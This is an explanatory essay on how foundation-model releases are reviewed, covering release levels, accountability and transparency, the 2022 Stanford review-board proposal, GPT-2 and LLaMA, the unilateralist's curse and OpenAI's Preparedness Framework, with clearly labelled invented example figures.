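# Reviewing the release of foundation models: accountability, transparency and the risks of the review itself

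## What a release review is and what can go wrong with one

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many uses. Releasing one means giving people outside the developer access to it, from a few chosen testers to anyone who wants to download it. A release review is the process of examining a model before release and deciding whether to release it, when, to whom and on what conditions, or advising whoever decides. The review body is the group of people or the institution that carries out the review.

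Some review bodies are part of the company that built the model, while others are government testers or outside experts. Researchers at Stanford proposed a review board for foundation models in 2022. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release under this framework. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

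The usual argument for reviewing models before release is that developers know far more about them than anyone else does. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this information asymmetry to argue for a regulator that must approve a model before it is released. A review narrows the gap for the review body, but everyone else then knows less than both the developer and the review body. Most of the difficulties below come from that.

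### From fully closed to fully open

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Wider access step by step, with time in between to study harms | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
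| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface, mostly typing something in and getting something back | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | A connection from the user's own software, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, its training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

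Further down the table, outsiders can study and audit a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over what people do with it. Solaiman sees a second tension, because closed release concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems.

For a review body, the most important distinction is between the fourth level and the fifth. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. With hosted or API access, the files stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses the model, cut off a customer or shut down the whole service. This is called structured access. With a download, users have the files themselves and can copy them, share them and run them on machines the developer doesn't know about. The developer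 has no way to find or delete all the copies. Solaiman points out that users can also remove the content filters.

Vetting the people who may download the weights does not solve this. Solaiman says such gating is still some barrier but is unreliable as a technical mechanism, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the weights on. Staged release can also be fragile. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

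If reviewers wrongly pass a model with downloadable weights, the mistake is permanent. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, which stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with it.

API release, which lets developers reverse mistakes, was the most common approach among the models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which adds that limited access leaves less room for independent checking. Few releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, a finding that goes against Mozilla's own campaign for open models.

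Mozilla also estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks they can complete. If that is roughly right, somebody else will offer a downloadable model with similar abilities a few months after a hosted model is held back, unless a review holds that model back too.

### Answering for a decision

People use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

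A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything but can report a failure to a parliament that can. But Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

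The definition is useful because it distinguishes accountability from publishing information and from consultation. A company that publishes a long safety document informs people, but it does not give an account in Bovens's sense if the document is addressed to nobody in particular and nobody is entitled to ask a follow-up question. Consulting people before a decision does not make a company accountable either, since account-giving concerns what the actor has done. Bovens admits that the line between consultation and accountability is thin in practice. A release review is close to that line because a developer that must justify a planned release to a body with a veto is answering for a decision, even though the release has not happened yet.

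In a release review, the developer answers to the review body, and the review body should in turn have to explain to someone why it passed one model and blocked another. Otherwise, officials might question a developer closely while answering to nobody themselves.

It is unclear whether a voluntary review counts as accountability. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment of the same idea, refers to a "formal, moral or practical obligation". But Bovens also requires that the actor feel bound to come forward, and a developer who can leave as soon as the questions become unpleasant is only weakly bound.

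### Disclosing it

Accountability requires transparency, because a forum needs information before it can question anyone, but disclosing information does not by itself create a forum.

A review body can disclose its criteria (the tests and the thresholds a model has to meet), its evidence (what the tests found and how much access the testers had), its reasons for drawing a conclusion from that evidence, and the outcome, which may be a pass, a pass with conditions, a delay or a refusal. It can disclose each of these to the public, to a legislature or court, or to an expert whom both sides trust.

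The arguments for secrecy do not apply to all twelve combinations. If a test gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, the public should not read the transcript, but a cleared expert can. If a review body publishes its exact test questions, developers can train their models on them. Neither argument does much to justify hiding the outcome of a review, and most of the reasons for it could also be published with a little editing.

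### How a review can do harm

A review can cause delay, leaks, capture, political discretion, unequal access and false assurance. It can also be so opaque that nobody notices these problems.

Delay is the most obvious problem with a release review. While reviewers work, people who would benefit from the model go without it, and a rival that skips the review may get to market first. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases, but said it gains confidence in return.

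Leaks become more likely with each person who handles the weights or reads a finding about how to misuse them, because any of these people could lose the material or pass it on. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety test suite. Both parties first approved the code that would run. The weights and the encrypted questions then went into a sealed computing environment at Google, so that during the test AVERI did not see the weights and Google did not see the questions. This arrangement cannot protect a dangerous finding in the same way, because AVERI had to read the answers to grade them.

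Capture means that a review body comes to serve those it reviews, or those who appoint it, because it depends on them for money, staff or access. A related danger is political discretion. Officials who aren't bound by written criteria can delay one company's model and approve another's for reasons unrelated to risk. Critics see both dangers in the recent history of CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Commerce Department and has since been renamed. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The critics worry that the government might mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million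 a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The report of the new arrangement relies on two anonymous former officials, and the critics are describing something that could happen.

Unequal access arises when some developers know the rules and others have to guess, or when a review lets favoured partners use a model early. The unpublished US framework has drawn both complaints. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry do not know which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.

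False assurance is more confidence in a model than passing a review justifies. A pass means that reviewers did not find the dangers they looked for in the time they had, but customers may take it to mean that the model is safe. Brundage (2026), in a paper on auditing AI developers, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. He has an interest in this conclusion because he works at AVERI, which offers one way to judge such claims, but the gap he describes is hard to deny.

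Secrecy makes the other problems worse, because outsiders who see neither the criteria nor the reasons for a decision cannot tell whether a delay was careful or political, or whether a model passed on merit or as a favour. A columnist at Semafor agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but thought the US government had little to hide as yet, because the science of evaluating these models is so young. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

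### A worked example

The next few numbers are invented. They only show how the arithmetic of a review works.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 5% of which are dangerous. The reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Passed | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

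Of the 870 models that pass, 15 (1.7%) are dangerous, an improvement on the 5% among all models reviewed. Of the 130 that the reviewers block, only 35 (27%) are dangerous, so nearly three in four blocked developers have a legitimate grievance. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate on safe models means many are wrongly blocked. If only 1% of models were dangerous, fewer than 7% of the models these reviewers blocked would be dangerous.

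In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that reviewers catch and f the share of safe models that they wrongly block, then the share of passed models that are dangerous is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A pass may also create false assurance and lead people to use a model more, for example when hospitals connect it to their records or companies stop checking its work. A passed model is 2.9 times less likely to be dangerous than a submitted one, so if a pass leads to 2.9 times the exposure, the expected harm per released model is the same as without the review. Measured by total harm across all models, exposure has to rise 3.3 times to cancel the benefit, because the review lets out 15 dangerous models instead of 50. Either way, about three times the exposure is enough, and the review has then blocked 95 safe models without reducing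 harm.

Resubmission would increase the chance that a dangerous model is approved. If a developer could submit the same model again, and the reviewers' errors were independent between attempts, the model would get through within two attempts 51% of the time. In practice, the errors are probably not independent and developers usually change something before resubmitting, but a review body that does not count attempts will overestimate how reliably it stops dangerous models.

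If review outcomes are secret, outsiders can't work out the 70% and the 10%. They see 870 models on the market and, if every danger eventually shows itself, learn that 15 of them were dangerous. To calculate the share of dangerous models that reviewers miss, they would have to divide 15 by 50, but 35 of those 50 were blocked in private. The share of safe models wrongly blocked is 95 divided by 950, and all 95 are hidden. Outsiders would see the same thing if there were no review and 1.7% of all models were dangerous.

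Publishing the number of refusals is not enough to show whether reviewers are competent. If about 17 in 1,000 models are dangerous, reviewers who block 13% of models at random will block 130 of every 1,000 and leave about 15 dangerous ones on the market. To tell these reviewers from competent ones, somebody has to read the evidence and reasons for the refusals or retest a sample of the blocked models. Reviewers also have some trouble judging their own decisions, because a blocked model never builds up a record in use that could prove them wrong.

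### What developers disclose today

Much of what outsiders can learn about a model before or at its release comes from the developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use afterwards. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own transparency reports, half as many as the year before, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the result or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

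The average came to 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The last two averages are not directly comparable, because only nine of the indicators stayed the same between those editions and 55 were entirely new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, says that the team deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. The team also compiled more of the reports itself this time, and those scored about half as well as the ones that companies wrote.

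But some of the decline is real. Of the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both years, seven had lower scores in the second. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Companies also stopped answering some questions that had not changed. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Nobody can say precisely how much of the 17-point drop reflects new secrecy and how much reflects harder questions.

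Seven of the 13 companies disclose the risk thresholds that guide their decisions. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their flagship model's risks before release and reported the results when they released it. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat the risk evaluation. The same four companies and Amazon name the outside parties they contract to evaluate risk. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba are among those that do not. By contrast, 12 of the 13 publish evaluations of what their models can do. The reason is surely at least partly commercial, as Wan and colleagues suggest. Good capability results sell the product, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

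These indicators cover criteria and evidence, as distinguished above. A new one is whether the developer has an internal or external body that reviews core issues before deployment. None covers whether a company gives its reasons for a particular release.

The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, so they predate the government frameworks and incidents of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a later scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It ranks Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first in risk assessment. It also includes a survey, which the companies fill in themselves, with six questions on external safety testing before deployment.

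## The foundation models review board proposed at Stanford in 2022

In May 2022, four researchers at Stanford proposed a board to advise AI developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models. Developers would still make the final decision, but the public would learn when they went against the board's advice. The proposal grew out of an argument that began three years earlier, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld most of it.

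### GPT-2, in four steps

GPT-2 could write a coherent nine-paragraph news article from two sentences about unicorns. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam (Crootof, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, and released the smallest first.

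| 2019 | Weights in the released version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from the larger versions, and a simple detector for such text |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a legal agreement that others could reuse for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million (the full model) | A revised report |

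OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of the field from Stanford. It used some of that time to have four research partners study the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University examined how easily machine-written disinformation fools people. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on specialised text.

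The early results were worrying. In one group of readers in the Cornell research, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, so the 72% reflects what a propagandist could do with the model rather than the model alone. OpenAI found that automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s, in percent, but thought a usable detector needed at least 99.9%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

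In August OpenAI said that such results had made it more cautious, and that it could still change its plan to release the full model, depending on what a partner found or whether people misused the third version. It released the full model in November.

OpenAI told the public a good deal about the release, but it made every decision itself. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, explains that its partners also needed its approval before they published anything. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, which is a narrow exception, but presumably it would also have decided what counted as unsafe.

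Some critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others said it should rename itself ClosedAI. Crootof, a law professor, was more sympathetic, but she saw that any developer could overstate a risk to justify keeping something valuable to itself. As a partial remedy, she proposed that developers publish what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can weigh the stated danger against the commercial benefit of secrecy. She also asked whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should do the weighing, and suspected that it might take several of these.

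OpenAI may well have been sincere, but outsiders had no way to verify that. They would have had the same problem if OpenAI had released everything on the first day and called it safe.

The staged release also depended on people outside OpenAI choosing not to publish similar models. By August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, built a copy of the full model and planned to publish it, but decided against it to help establish a norm of responsible release. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also withheld the large version of a similar model. But in August two graduates of Brown University published a full-size replica, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

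*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, concludes that progress in governing how the field shares its work has been slow. People who worried about the spread of AI met resistance from other researchers and from the institutions they were trying to change, where sharing code and models is routine.

The 2021 Stanford survey suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access during a staged release, a decision OpenAI had made itself. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would cut them off for publishing something unflattering. The 2022 proposal expanded this idea into a full procedure.

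### What the board would do

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues began *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* by describing how developers' release policies differed. Meta, EleutherAI and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI gave the public API access only, and Microsoft gave API access to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree, but they thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its policy alone. One developer could do serious harm by releasing something unsafe, and developers that did not share what they learned would each have to discover the same harms separately, hurting themselves and the public in the process.

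The proposal limited the board to research access, meaning access for outside researchers to a developer's data, code and models. Product launches and trials with users were out of scope, so the board would have had no say over the launch of ChatGPT six months later.

Within that scope they broke a release down into four questions.

A developer can give direct access to an existing model by running tests for researchers, offering an API or providing the weights. It can also release the means of building a similar model, such as a paper, the code, the training data or computing power. A wealthy organisation could in principle build an equivalent model from a sufficiently detailed paper, although Liang and colleagues thought that papers in practice leave out too much. They also pointed out that researchers can work with the weights without the files leaving machines the developer controls.

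The proposal described three increasingly wide groups to whom a developer could release a model: colleagues the developer already trusts, researchers who apply in response to a public call, and everyone else. The board was meant for the second group.

**When.** Access should widen in stages, and each new stage should begin only once the developer has met conditions such as a period for analysis and a safety standard for the model. This is stricter than the approach OpenAI took with GPT-2, when it planned to release the full model within a few months unless it found a reason not to.

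Developers should maintain a released model as they would maintain software. Users should be able to report faults publicly, and developers should tell users when they change or withdraw a model.

The procedure itself had five steps:

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal with the aim of the work, the kind of access it needs and a plan for handling ethical and security risks.
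3. The board, which includes the developer, reviews the proposal and may put questions to the researcher.
4. On the board's recommendation, the developer approves, rejects or defers the proposal.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

Proposals would be two or three pages long and would state how much computing power the researcher needed. The board's chairs would assign each one to at least three reviewers, including the developer. The reviewers would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and how well it dealt with possible harms, and could negotiate a different kind of access. The chairs would then summarise the reviews and make the recommendation.

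The developer could ignore the board's recommendation, but the wider community would know. Liang and colleagues also expected the discussion to bring out new information that would sometimes change a developer's mind.

### Who would answer to whom

In this procedure, the researcher has to explain and justify herself, while the developer sits among her reviewers and then makes the decision. By Bovens's definition, the board would have held applicants to account quite thoroughly but developers only slightly.

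A developer that overrode the board would face some pressure, because repeatedly refusing good proposals on bias in its models would look bad. But the proposal requires only that departures from the board's advice be visible, and the developer need not give its reasons. A developer could also avoid the board altogether by never publishing a call. The companies that had released only papers about their largest models had the most to gain from staying away.

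Liang and colleagues wanted the board to be transparent by default and to keep information confidential only for compelling reasons. They left the board to decide whether to publish the proposals, reviews and decisions, whether researchers and reviewers should know each other's names, and whether the public should know the names of both groups.

The board was meant to develop norms one decision at a time, much as courts develop case law. Liang and colleagues thought people would find it easier to reason about a specific researcher's request for a certain kind of access to a specific model than about release in general. That seems right, but other developers can learn from a case only if they can read it. If the board published its decisions but not its reviews, developers could not tell whether it had refused a proposal because the research was dangerous or because it was poor.

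There are arguments for keeping some of a board's work secret. A proposal may contain an idea that a competitor could copy, or describe an attack that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing reviewers' names would expose conflicts of interest, but it might also make a junior academic reluctant to criticise a company whose models she needs. Most of these reasons weaken with time, so a board could publish much of its record once the research had appeared. None of them justifies hiding how often a developer overrode the board.

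The proposal also left the board's composition unsettled. Liang and colleagues wanted members from universities, industry and civil society who understood the technology and its social effects. They recognised that the public would not trust a board full of developers, and that a board without any might lose touch with reality or achieve little. They called for a pragmatic balance but did not say who would appoint or pay the members, although a board can be captured through either appointments or funding.

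### Five developers and one dangerous model

Part of the case for a board is that one developer acting alone can harm everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this can happen even when everybody means well. Suppose several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough to act. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

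If each of N people wrongly approves a harmful action with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take five developers that have each built much the same dangerous model, and suppose that each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so someone releases it 41% of the time. If the five vote and all accept the result, the model gets out only when at least three of them are wrong at once. The probability of that is

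10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Letting any member block a release would create the same problem in reverse, as Bostrom and colleagues show with the example of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a good model as dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it.

| Rule for five developers | Dangerous model gets out | Good model stays blocked |
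|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A veto could still be justified if releasing a dangerous model would be catastrophic and blocking a model would only be disappointing. For most models, a majority vote looks much better.

These numbers overstate the benefit of committees because they apply only if members err independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test report, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and voting does not help. If they share a report in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, a lone developer releases the dangerous model 25% of the time and a majority does so 5.4% of the time. Voting then cuts the risk by a factor of about five, compared with 48 when errors are independent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post,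 made the same point with the example of a population that takes all its opinions from one guru, so that any number of people agreeing with him still amounts to one opinion.

Sharing evidence should also make members better informed and so less often wrong, a benefit this calculation leaves out. A board therefore needs to share evidence without settling on a common judgement too early, a general attitude that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Reviewers could, for instance, write down their views before seeing anyone else's.

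Shared interests similarly make a panel less reliable. Suppose that the Stanford proposal's minimum panel of three decides by majority, though the proposal does not specify this. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a good research proposal, the panel wrongly rejects 2.8% of good proposals. Now suppose that one of the three is the developer, who always votes against research that might embarrass it. Both of the other reviewers must then approve such research, so the panel wrongly rejects 19% of good proposals of this kind, compared with 10% for one impartial reviewer working alone.

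Bostrom and colleagues also note that if only those able to take an action can vote, the group may leave out people who thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to take it. A board of AI developers would have this problem. Including academics and civil society members, as the Stanford design does, would reduce it.

The Stanford board's greatest weakness is that it could only advise. The curse disappears when everyone accepts the majority's verdict, but under this proposal each developer could still go ahead alone. If the board talked the five developers out of half of their mistaken releases, the chance that at least one of them releases the dangerous model would fall from 41% to 23%. To match a binding majority vote, the board would have to prevent about 98% of those mistakes. The proposal also covered only research access, so the board would not have stopped a commercial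 launch.

Voluntary deference sometimes works. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. With GPT-2, voluntary deference failed after six months, when someone declined to go along with it.

### Whether acting alone is so bad

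The main objection to all this is that plenty of progress has come from people who ignored what everyone around them thought. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people at work with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. They admit that the world might not be better if everyone had followed their principle in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective.

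*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* reverses that reply, arguing that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters still hold people back, and that a further rule in favour of deference would slow progress in most fields. Another comment on the post questions whether the theory fits such cases, because the mathematics assumes that everyone aims at the common good. The colleagues who would have stopped Ellsberg had been involved in what the papers revealed. AI developers don't fit the assumption very well either. They compete, so a developer that votes to hold back a rival's model may be protecting the public or its own sales.

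Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful way to decide when the curse matters. He accepts the theory but observes that institutions often already deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for development even if computer screening suggests side effects, because many later stages can catch a bad drug. The curse matters most where there are no such stages, and Armstrong lists rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three categories.

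By this test, the case for a board is strongest when a developer wants to share a model's weights, and weaker when it offers access through an API. But Crootof warned in 2019 that anyone who took the argument from irreversibility too far would never release anything.

### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023, nine months after the Stanford proposal, Meta tried vetted research access on its own when it announced LLaMA, a family of language models licensed for non-commercial research. Meta said it would approve applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. It gave the weights to the applicants it approved.

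About a week later, someone posted a link on the internet forum 4chan that let anyone download them. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risk before the release, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was freely available. Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) also mentions that members of Congress asked Meta to explain the release and argued that it was dangerous.

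The senators asked Meta the questions that a review body would have asked before the model was released, but it was already out, so the answers could affect only the next model.

The formula above helps explain the leak. Any recipient of the weights can release them to the world, whatever the others do. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk from each recipient, but giving more people access raises the total risk. OpenAI had recognised with GPT-2 that more partners would mean more research but also a greater chance of a leak.

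The Stanford board might not have prevented the leak. Applicants would have had to submit a plan for handling security risks, but Liang and colleagues did not list an applicant's ability to keep files safe among the review criteria, so even three excellent reviewers could have approved a careless laboratory. Liang and colleagues also suggested keeping the weights on the developer's machines, which would probably have helped more because researchers could have studied the models closely without receiving a copy.

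That solution also has a drawback, because the developer could see what the researchers were doing and cut them off. The Stanford survey of 2021 raised the concern that this would discourage auditors from publishing unfavorable findings. An independent body that controlled access to a hosted model could deal with both problems. The 2022 board could not have done so, since the developer kept the final decision.

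In July 2023 Meta instead made the next version available for both research and commercial use, under a licence and a policy that prohibits unlawful uses (*Llama 2*, 2023). The company argued that an open approach would make models better and safer and would let small businesses build on them. It had tested the model for misuse before release and published a guide to responsible use. These precautions are sensible, but Meta set them itself, and a licence does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

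### What developers got instead of a board

Nobody appears to have set up the board that Liang and colleagues proposed. A likely reason is that it offered developers too little. The board would have given them advice, help from researchers and someone to share responsibility with, but a company could get much of this by running its own access programme, without publicly disagreeing with anyone. Microsoft already had such a programme for academics, and Liang and colleagues used its call for proposals as an example for their own.

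OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society organisations, in 2019, during the GPT-2 release. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first published in October 2023, works much like an online questionnaire. A developer chooses one of three types of model (specialised, advanced or frontier) and should pick the more capable type if the model falls between two. The developer then chooses one of four kinds of release (open access, restricted access through an API or hosted service, a research release, or closed development) and indicates whether it is updating an existing model. The website then lists baseline practices, with further recommendations for developers who want to go beyond the minimum.

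The baseline for a specialised model with open weights, for example, includes internal safety tests before release, a public list of "key ingredients" such as computing power and the type of training data, and an internal process for deciding when not to release a model. The developer is also encouraged to test whether users could remove the safety features by training the model further.

This advice is practical, and a small developer could follow much of it immediately. But the developer classifies its own model, chooses how to release it and checks its own work. Liang and colleagues had written that the important question was how the community should decide, whereas the guidance gives individual developers good advice about what to decide. It helps developers who don't know good practice, which was a real problem in 2022, but does little about those who know the advice and have reasons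 not to follow it.

Staged release did become normal practice, and it is now more elaborate than when OpenAI carried it out fairly publicly in 2019. Wan and colleagues describe models passing through internal use, trusted outside testers, trials that compare versions on live users, and launches limited to certain products or countries before becoming generally available. Only seven of the 13 developers they scored in 2025 disclose the stages of their releases, so outsiders cannot follow the process at the other six.

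*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that a developer's own ethics board could set rules for release and review individual models, much as institutional review boards review research on human subjects. How much such a board reduces risk would depend on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions bind the company. A developer can give an internal board the final say, which the Stanford board lacked, but the internal board's members may depend on the company whose models they review.

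## OpenAI's internal review boards

OpenAI reviews its own models before it releases them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, examines the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Most of the rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy the company introduced in December 2023 and revised in April 2025.

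### From test results to a decision

The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI sets a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing danger and a Critical threshold for models that could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

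A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent that harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

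| | Who appoints it | What it can block | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Nothing; it recommends | Nothing under its own name |
| Leadership (the chief executive or a designated person) | The board | Any release | Test results, safeguards and reasons for major releases, with redactions |
| Safety and Security Committee | The board | Under the framework, the committee reviews decisions and the full board can reverse them | The framework sets no duty to publish |

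The leadership also picks the group's chair, decides whether to reappoint members and can act without consulting the group. OpenAI states this explicitly so that the group cannot "filibuster" a release.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The public gets the company's reasons for a release but cannot tell whether the leadership followed the group's advice. The board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would have had no more power than this group, but the public would have seen any departure from its advice.

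The invented figures from the worked example above show why that matters. If the leadership overrode one block in five, it would release 7 more dangerous models and 19 more safe ones, raising the dangerous share of released models from 1.7% to 2.5%. Some of those overrides would be good decisions, but if one of the 7 dangerous models later caused harm, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had missed the danger or the leadership had overruled them.

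The board had a more direct view under the first version of the framework, which called for the advisory group to send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported in 2023. The 2025 version instead gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. A director who has to ask for a report must already suspect something, and so may miss a problem that nobody has mentioned but that receiving every report might have revealed.

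Sam Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors led the committee when OpenAI (2024) announced it. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on decisions he would make himself. OpenAI later gave the committee the job of approving the company's criteria for model launches.

### What is voluntary and what the law requires

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

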